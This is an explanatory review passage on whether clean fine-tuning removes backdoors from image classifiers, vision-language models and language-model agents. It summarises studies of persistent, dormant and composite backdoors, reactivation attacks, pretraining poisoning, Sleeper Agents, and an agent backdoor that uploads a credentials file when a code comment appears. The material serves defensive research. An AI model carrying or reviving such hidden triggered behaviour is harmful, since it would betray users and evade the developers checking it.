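| Exact purification | 1.1 | 4.9 | 2.5 | 0.4 |
| Path-Aware Minimization | 3.9 | 2.7 | 3.3 | 8.3 |

In exact purification, the defender knows the real trigger and trains the model on correctly labeled pictures that contain it. A model repaired this way can resist retraining about as well as a clean one, though no real defender could count on knowing the trigger.

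To explain the difference, Min and colleagues mixed the weights of the backdoored and repaired models in varying proportions, following the same kind of line as Wei and colleagues. With exact purification, the backdoor stayed off until more than 80% of the mixture came from the backdoored model. With the other defences, the ASR had already passed 20% at about an even mixture. Min and colleagues conclude that ordinary defences stop as soon as the ASR is low, while the model is still close to the backdoored one, so a little retraining restores the backdoor.

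Exact purification also teaches the model the right answer for the real trigger, so distance may not be the only reason it works. The comparison between BTI-DBF and Path-Aware Minimization is better evidence. BTI-DBF reconstructs an approximate trigger and trains the model to ignore it. Path-Aware Minimization, which Min and colleagues propose, uses the same reconstructed triggers but computes each update at a point part of the way back towards the backdoored model:

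minimise over W the loss at W + ρ(W₀ − W)/‖W₀ − W‖

Path-Aware Minimization evaluates its loss at a point partway back toward the backdoored model's weights, W₀, and the number ρ sets how far back. The loss covers clean pictures and pictures with the reconstructed trigger, all correctly labelled. Because the backdoor is stronger at that point, training has to push the weights further from W₀ to remove it. Backdoors returned easily after BTI-DBF but not after Path-Aware Minimization, which lowered clean accuracy by about two percentage points. Min and colleagues used different values of ρ for different attacks on CIFAR-10, which a defender who doesn't know the attack could not do, though they report that the results vary little once ρ exceeds 0.3.

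The contrast with clean models depends on how much poisoned data the test uses. Min and colleagues used few poisoned pictures, partly because ten BadNets pictures would have raised a clean model's ASR considerably too. The range in which the test is informative can be narrow. Fu and Gao (2026), in *Suppression Is Not Erasure*, retrained language models on five poisoned examples after various defences had removed a backdoor. After one epoch, most of these models had an ASR above 90% again while the clean model was still at 0%, but after two epochs the clean model had reached 100% as well.

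Min and colleagues did not test super-fine-tuning. Its large steps might move a model further from the backdoored one than the defences in the table do. Sha and colleagues measured a low ASR at a poisoning rate of 0.1%, which is consistent with that, but they retrained at a lower learning rate, so their results are not directly comparable with those of Min and colleagues.

Zhu, Wei and colleagues (2026) also used this test in *Rethinking Backdoor Adversarial Unlearning through the Lens of Catastrophic Forgetting*. They found that retraining raised the ASR above 80% in most cases for models treated with three leading defences, while clean models resisted it. They describe Path-Aware Minimization's results as promising, but argue that it is limited against attacks whose triggers are hard to reconstruct, because it relies on reconstructed triggers.

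### Dormant backdoors

An attacker may not need to retrain the model. Min and colleagues also showed that someone who can only query a repaired model can make the backdoor work again by finding small changes to pictures that contain the trigger. These changes raised the ASR by 66 percentage points on average and had little effect on clean models. When the attacker prepared the changes against a different defence from the one the defender had used, the average ASR was 32%.

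Zhu, Liang and Wu (2024), in *Breaking the False Sense of Security in Backdoor Defense through Re-Activation Attack*, describe such backdoors as dormant. They first identify the neurons that respond most to the trigger in the backdoored model, then measure how similarly the same neurons behave in the defended model. Their "backdoor existence coefficient" is the average over all layers of

(S_D − S_C) / (1 − S_C)

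where S_D is the similarity between the defended and backdoored models, and S_C is the similarity between a clean model and the backdoored one. A backdoored model scores 1 and a clean model 0. Many defended models scored high even though their ASR was close to zero. Feature Shift Tuning scored especially high, which is awkward for a method meant to make the earlier layers change their features. Zhu, Liang and Wu suggest that it mainly cuts the connection between those features and the last layer.

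The coefficient may overstate how much of the backdoor remains. A defended model starts from the backdoored model's weights, so even without a backdoor it would probably resemble that model more than a separately trained clean model does.

They then altered the triggers slightly to test whether the new versions would activate the backdoors. On CIFAR-10, with full access to the model, the average ASR rose from 4.4% to 96.0% after FT-SAM and from 2.4% to 96.5% after Feature Shift Tuning. With queries alone, it reached 75.1% and 55.3%, respectively. But small, carefully chosen changes can fool clean models too. With full access, the same method succeeded 85.0% of the time on clean CIFAR-10 models, compared with 93.9% on defended ones. The gap was wider on Tiny ImageNet, at 39.8% against 71.0%. Over four combinations of network and dataset, the averages were 61.7% for clean models and 79.3% for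 defended ones. The difference between those averages is better evidence of a surviving backdoor than the 96% figures.

*Backdoor Mitigation via Invertible Pruning Masks* (2025) includes a similar test of a newer defence on traffic signs. The defence was about as vulnerable to reactivation as FT-SAM, and in half the cases the ASR stayed below 50%.

Zhu, Liang and Wu also tested CLIP, a model that matches pictures with text. Fine-tuning on clean data had reduced the average ASR of four backdoors from 92.6% to 56.8%, and the altered triggers brought it back to 92.1%. After CleanCLIP, a fine-tuning method designed for such models, the altered triggers raised the average ASR from 26.8% to 80.5%.

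### Vision-language models

Vision-language models describe pictures or answer questions about them. In *Purifying Backdoored Large Vision-Language Models by Removing Hijacked Directions*, Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) looked for the remains of backdoors directly in the weights of two such models, LLaVA-1.5 and Qwen3-VL. They planted the backdoors by fine-tuning the adapter, the part that passes information from the image encoder to the language model.

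Researchers subtracted the adapter's original weights from its fine-tuned ones and broke the difference, ΔW, into its main directions of change. Most of these directions lay within 30 degrees of those produced by clean fine-tuning, but a few were more than 70 degrees away. Removing those few "hijacked" directions from LLaVA's weights reduced the attack success rate to nearly zero. Keeping only those directions also gave a low rate, so the backdoor needs both them and the rest of the update.

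Yang and colleagues then measured how much of the change along the hijacked directions, D, survived each defence:

r = Σ‖ΔW′ᵀD‖² / Σ‖ΔWᵀD‖²

Here ΔW′ is the difference between the weights after the defence and the original weights, and the sums run over the layers. If r is 1, the defence removed nothing along these directions. After clean fine-tuning, fine-pruning and two other pruning methods, r was at least 0.93. It was at most 0.17 after OrthoPurify, the paper's own method, which subtracts the hijacked directions from the weights. OrthoPurify needs the original weights and a few clean examples to estimate which directions are normal.

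A backdoor can stop working even when r stays high. Fine-pruning cut the ASR of BadNets on LLaVA's picture descriptions to 0.6% but left the hijacked directions almost intact. When Yang and colleagues retrained the fine-pruned model on poisoned examples, 50 were enough to restore a high ASR, whereas the backdoor returned much more slowly after OrthoPurify. They did not include clean fine-tuning in this retraining test. In the main experiments on LLaVA's picture descriptions, clean fine-tuning had left the ASR above 83% for five of the six attacks, so the backdoor had remained active in most cases. They fine-tuned on 1,000 clean examples for two epochs, without super-fine-tuning's learning rate schedule.

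## Does the finding carry over to language models?

Clean fine-tuning usually weakens backdoors in language models too, but it often leaves part of the behaviour in place, and an attacker who anticipates fine-tuning can build a backdoor that survives it. Sha and colleagues tested only image classifiers, so the evidence on language models comes from later researchers, who tested the general idea of cleaning a model by further training but not super-fine-tuning specifically.

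Some of these researchers cite the 2022 paper as support. In *Understanding and Enhancing Backdoor Persistency in LLM Agent Post-Training*, Zhan, Lyu and colleagues (2026) list it among studies of clean fine-tuning as a light remedy for language models, although it does not study language models. They call their own results consistent with it. In *Backdoor Decontamination Dynamics in LLM Agents*, Huang, Puri and colleagues (2026) cite it for the narrower claim that sufficiently aggressive fine-tuning can remove backdoors in some settings, and describe the evidence on fine-tuning as mixed.

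### Agents that repair software

Zhan and colleagues studied agents that fix bugs. An agent is a language model that can use tools, for example to run commands and edit files. Developers often build an agent from another party's model. They first train the model on examples of completed tasks, then use reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and receives a reward for success. Because this training is already part of building the agent, any clean-up it achieves takes no extra work, as in the transfer-based scenario.

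The researchers planted a backdoor in models with 3, 7 and 30 billion weights. When a certain comment appeared in the code, the agent ran a command that uploaded a credentials file to the attacker's server. Then, acting as the developer, the researchers trained each model on 5,000 clean examples for 3,000 updates. They kept the learning rate constant at the peak rate they had used to plant the backdoor, so this training comes close to conventional fine-tuning.

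Clean training reduced the ASR from 100% in all three models to 8% in the 3-billion model, 20% in the 7-billion model and 7% in the 30-billion model. Reinforcement learning left it almost unchanged, at 7%, 20% and 8%. Each figure comes from 100 test cases, so one point is one case. In a variant of the test where the trigger came as early as possible in the agent's work, the 30-billion model's ASR rose from 6% to 12% during reinforcement learning. Zhan and colleagues do not know why.

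Reinforcement learning probably had little effect because it changed the weights much less. Its learning rate peaked at a hundredth of the earlier rate, and it lasted 150 updates instead of 3,000. The trigger also never appeared in the training tasks, so the reward did not discourage the model from responding to it.

More clean training helped much more when the data was new. Another 3,100 updates on the same examples lowered the 7-billion-parameter model's attack success rate from 20% to 17%. When the researchers switched to 4,871 new examples, the rate fell to 2%. But the new examples were failed attempts at fixing bugs, and Zhan and colleagues did not establish that the model remained useful after training on them.

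The result for the 30-billion-parameter model is less informative than it looks, because a developer who compared the model with the original would have rejected it. Planting the backdoor cut the share of test problems the model could solve from 33.7% to 6.7%, and the clean training did not restore its performance.

### Why clean training weakens a backdoor

Zhan and colleagues also give a short derivation of what one clean update does to a backdoor:

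L_b(after) ≈ L_b(before) − ε(g_b · g_c)

Here L_b is the model's error in giving the attacker's response to the trigger, so a low value means a strong backdoor. The learning rate is ε, and g_b and g_c are the gradients of the backdoor error and the error on clean data. If the two gradients point in broadly opposite directions, their dot product is negative, and an update on clean data raises L_b and weakens the backdoor. The dot product was negative in all three models before the clean-up, which fits the fall in ASR.

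If the gradients are at right angles, their product is zero and a clean update has no effect on the backdoor at any learning rate. If they point the same way, clean training strengthens the backdoor. A higher learning rate only makes the effect larger. But the formula holds only for small steps, and super-fine-tuning takes large ones, so we can't use it to tell whether that method would work on language models.

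An attacker who prepares a model for clean fine-tuning can keep far more of the backdoor. In the 7-billion-parameter model, the attack success rate after clean fine-tuning was 74% with this preparation and 20% without it.

### Backdoors built to survive

In *Persistent Backdoor Attacks under Continual Fine-Tuning of LLMs*, Cui, Han and colleagues (2026) had reached a similar conclusion with smaller models. They planted backdoors in models that classified film reviews as positive or negative. A short string at the end of a review triggered the backdoor, which made the model refuse to answer. They then fine-tuned each model on clean reviews, which should favour the defender because the backdoor targets the same task.

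The table gives the ASR before and after this clean-up, in per cent.

| Backdoor | 0.5 billion weights | 1 billion weights | 1.5 billion weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed trigger of rare words | 100 → 70 | 87 → 4 | 46 → 0 |
| Trigger chosen for initial success | 100 → 91 | 100 → 77 | 100 → 4 |
| Direct edit of the weights | 69 → 48 | 49 → 53 | 53 → 54 |
| Trigger chosen to survive fine-tuning | 100 → 100 | 100 → 100 | 100 → 100 |

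Fine-tuning nearly eliminated the simple backdoor in the two larger models, but in the smallest the backdoor kept most of its success rate. In the 1.5-billion-parameter model, it had worked less than half the time before fine-tuning, so its drop to zero there is weaker evidence for fine-tuning than it seems. Backdoors planted by editing the model directly worked only about half the time in the two larger models, but clean fine-tuning did not reduce their success rate at all. This agrees with earlier work, cited by Huang and colleagues, in which such backdoors could survive later fine-tuning.

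Cui and colleagues then trained the models on mathematics and programming, mixing in some clean reviews, as developers often do to stop a model from forgetting an earlier task. The persistent backdoor still had an ASR of at least 99% in all three models. The reviews had helped preserve both the backdoor and the earlier skill. When the researchers left them out, the backdoor's ASR in the 1.5-billion-parameter model fell to 67%, and the model's accuracy on reviews fell from 88% to 81%.

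A defender may do better by looking for the trigger while the model is in use. A detector that examines the model's internal activity caught 99% of inputs with the persistent trigger, although it also flagged 10% of clean inputs.

### Removing an unknown backdoor by way of a known one

Huang and colleagues tested a different procedure. The defender installs a second backdoor, whose trigger they know, and then trains the model to ignore that trigger, hoping that this will also remove the attacker's unknown backdoor.

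The researchers used Qwen3-8B, a model with 8 billion weights, as an agent with simulated tools for banking, office work and daily life. The triggers included a city in the user's profile, a range of internet addresses and the language of the request. The malicious actions included transferring money, changing a password and deleting files.

Installing the second backdoor erased the original one in about 56% of 115 experiments. Of the rest, Huang and colleagues count 15 in which the original trigger still caused the original action, 10 in which it did so only occasionally, and 19 in which it set off the defender's backdoor instead. These 44 runs are 38% of the total, so the 56% probably leaves out some runs.

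In the second step, unlearning, Huang and colleagues trained the model on examples that contained the defender's trigger and a harmless response. This brought the original backdoor's ASR below 5% in 35 of 40 runs. Teaching the model to carry on with the user's task worked in 21 of 22 runs, compared with 14 of 18 for teaching it to announce the trigger and refuse the malicious action. Huang and colleagues conclude that unlearning removes almost all the backdoors that survive the first step. However, the 40 runs seem to include backdoors that the first step had already erased, so unlearning may work less often on those that survived.

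An attacker can make removal harder by planting several backdoors at once. When a model had two to four, the first step erased only 36% of them, but unlearning the defender's backdoor still cleared 19 of 21.

The repaired models still differed internally from clean ones. Huang and colleagues examined one with a tool that estimates which words each layer makes more likely. The model behaved normally when given the original trigger, but words connected with the trigger remained among the top ten candidates in its intermediate layers. Repaired image classifiers can also keep dormant backdoors, but the traces in the language model do not by themselves show that an attacker could revive the backdoor behaviour.

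These results support further training as a remedy, but they support clean fine-tuning only indirectly. The main results include no comparison with the same amount of clean training alone, so it is unclear how much the known backdoor contributes.

### Clean training after poisoned pretraining

The best-known earlier result, from *Sleeper Agents*, suggested the opposite. Hubinger and colleagues (2024) used fine-tuning to put two kinds of backdoor into one of Anthropic's Claude models. According to *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025), the backdoors survived standard post-training, the stage that turns a raw language model into an assistant. This was especially true in larger models and in models that reasoned in hidden text before answering.

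Souly and colleagues mainly studied pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns from text, much of it from the public web. They found that 250 poisoned documents were enough to plant a backdoor in models with 600 million to 13 billion weights. For the largest model, that was 0.00016% of the training text.

To see how long such a backdoor lasts, they took a partly trained model with 6.9 billion weights and taught it to switch from English to German after a trigger phrase. Once the ASR was close to 100%, they continued pretraining on clean text for at least 1,700 steps. The ASR fell slowly, in a pattern that depended on how they had mixed the poisoned examples into the earlier training. In one case it fell faster at first than in another but was higher after 3,000 steps, so a short clean-up test may not predict the result of a longer one.

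In a related experiment, the poisoned model at first also switched language after phrases that resembled the trigger. Training on clean data quickly stopped the response to these phrases, but the response to the real trigger faded slowly, which for a time made the backdoor harder to discover.

Souly and colleagues found that their pretraining backdoors did not survive later post-training, but they do not regard this as a refutation of Hubinger and colleagues' *Sleeper Agents*. Souly's team used smaller models and only supervised fine-tuning, whereas Hubinger's team also used reinforcement learning and hidden reasoning, which may be closer to real practice.

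### When clean data strengthens a backdoor

Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026), in *Homeopathic Learning*, found a case in which adding clean data creates a backdoor. They told Qwen3-8B to answer only in German and had it write 5,000 lists of numbers in response to prompts from a user called Michael. The lists contained no German, but a model can pick up a trait by training on such data if an otherwise identical model with that trait wrote it.

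A fresh copy of the model never answered in German after training on the poisoned lists alone. When Clarke and colleagues added 100,000 ordinary lists for other users, it answered Michael in German 72% of the time and everyone else in English. Training for the same number of steps on the poisoned lists alone had no effect, so the extra training was not the cause.

Their explanation is that the poisoned lists do not reveal whether the German goes with the task or with the name. Clean lists show the same task without the German, so the model attributes it to the name. They express this in a simple statistical model, in which the strength of the backdoor is

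L = 1 / [1 + c/nₚ + c/(a + q·n_c)]

where nₚ and n_c are the numbers of poisoned and clean examples, and q runs from 0 to 1 as the clean examples become more like the poisoned ones. The constants a and c set how strongly training resists linking the behaviour to the task and to the trigger. With their illustrative values of a = 50 and c = 1,500, and with 5,000 poisoned examples, L is about 0.03 without clean data. With 100,000 closely matching clean examples it is about 0.76. Completely unrelated data (q = 0) leaves it at 0.03, and in the experiment, too, general instructions in place of the clean lists produced no German.

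The effect also occurs in image classifiers. Clarke and colleagues labelled 500 digits between 0 and 4 as sevens and marked each with a white patch. The patch made the classifier label other digits as sevens 9.8% of the time, and 60.5% of the time once they had added 9,000 clean digits to the training data.

Clarke and colleagues' result is consistent with that of Sha and colleagues. Clarke and colleagues mixed clean data with the poison in a single training run, whereas a defender who fine-tunes a finished model uses only clean data. Their result also means that adding clean data to a suspicious dataset is no substitute for cleaning it, and that training a model on the suspicious part alone is a poor test of whether that part is harmless.

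### What differs between the cases

Model size does not explain the results well. In the experiments by Zhan and colleagues, the 7-billion-parameter model kept more of its backdoor than either the smaller or the larger one. In those by Cui and colleagues, the first two backdoors in the table persisted most in the smallest model, but that model was also the only one in which the directly edited backdoor weakened. Cui and colleagues also used triggers of different lengths for different models, which makes the sizes harder to compare. *Sleeper Agents* found that backdoors persisted more in larger models. Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models*, ran several attacks under common conditions and likewise found that success depended heavily on the model and did not rise steadily with size.

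How the attacker planted the backdoor matters more clearly. Zhan and colleagues made variants of one backdoored model that differed mainly in how strongly they linked the trigger to the malicious action. After the same clean fine-tuning, the variant with the weakest link had an ASR of 23% and the one with the strongest had up to 95%. Before fine-tuning, a tester who checked only whether the trigger worked could have mistaken them all for the same attack. The direct edits in the table above also show that a backdoor can be unreliable but still hard to remove.

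The effect of the clean data's content is less clear. In an earlier version of their experiment, Zhan and colleagues used partly overlapping data for planting, testing and clean-up, and the ASR fell only to 40% in the 7-billion model and 49% in the 3-billion model. Clean data close to the trigger's usual context might be expected to work best, since it would change the parts of the model on which the backdoor relies. However, the tests may have been easier for the attacker, because they included tasks more like those on which the model had learned the backdoor. A low ASR on unfamiliar tasks may therefore understate the risk on familiar ones.

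### Zhang's later work on backdoors

Sha and colleagues had called for more advanced attacks, and Zhang later studied some against language models. In *Instruction Backdoor Attacks Against Customized LLMs* (2024), he and his co-authors put the backdoor in the customisation prompt, the standing instructions that adapt a general chatbot to a purpose. Clean fine-tuning is the wrong remedy here, because the malicious rule is in the prompt rather than in the weights. A user would have to inspect or replace the instructions.

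*Composite Backdoor Attacks Against Large Language Models* (2024) studies backdoors planted through poisoned training data. Such a backdoor is in the model's weights, so a defender could at least try to remove it by fine-tuning. The attack places several trigger words in different parts of the prompt, and the backdoor activates only when all of them are present. Someone who found one of the words and tested it alone would therefore see nothing unusual.

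Zhang's more recent work includes *The Ripple Effect* (2025), on unforeseen complications of backdoor attacks, and *BadTV*, which CISPA lists among his 2026 publications. *BadTV* is about backdoors in task vectors, which are ready-made changes to a model's weights that users add to give it a new skill. Adding a task vector requires no training, so fine-tuning would be an extra step, as it is in the standalone scenario.
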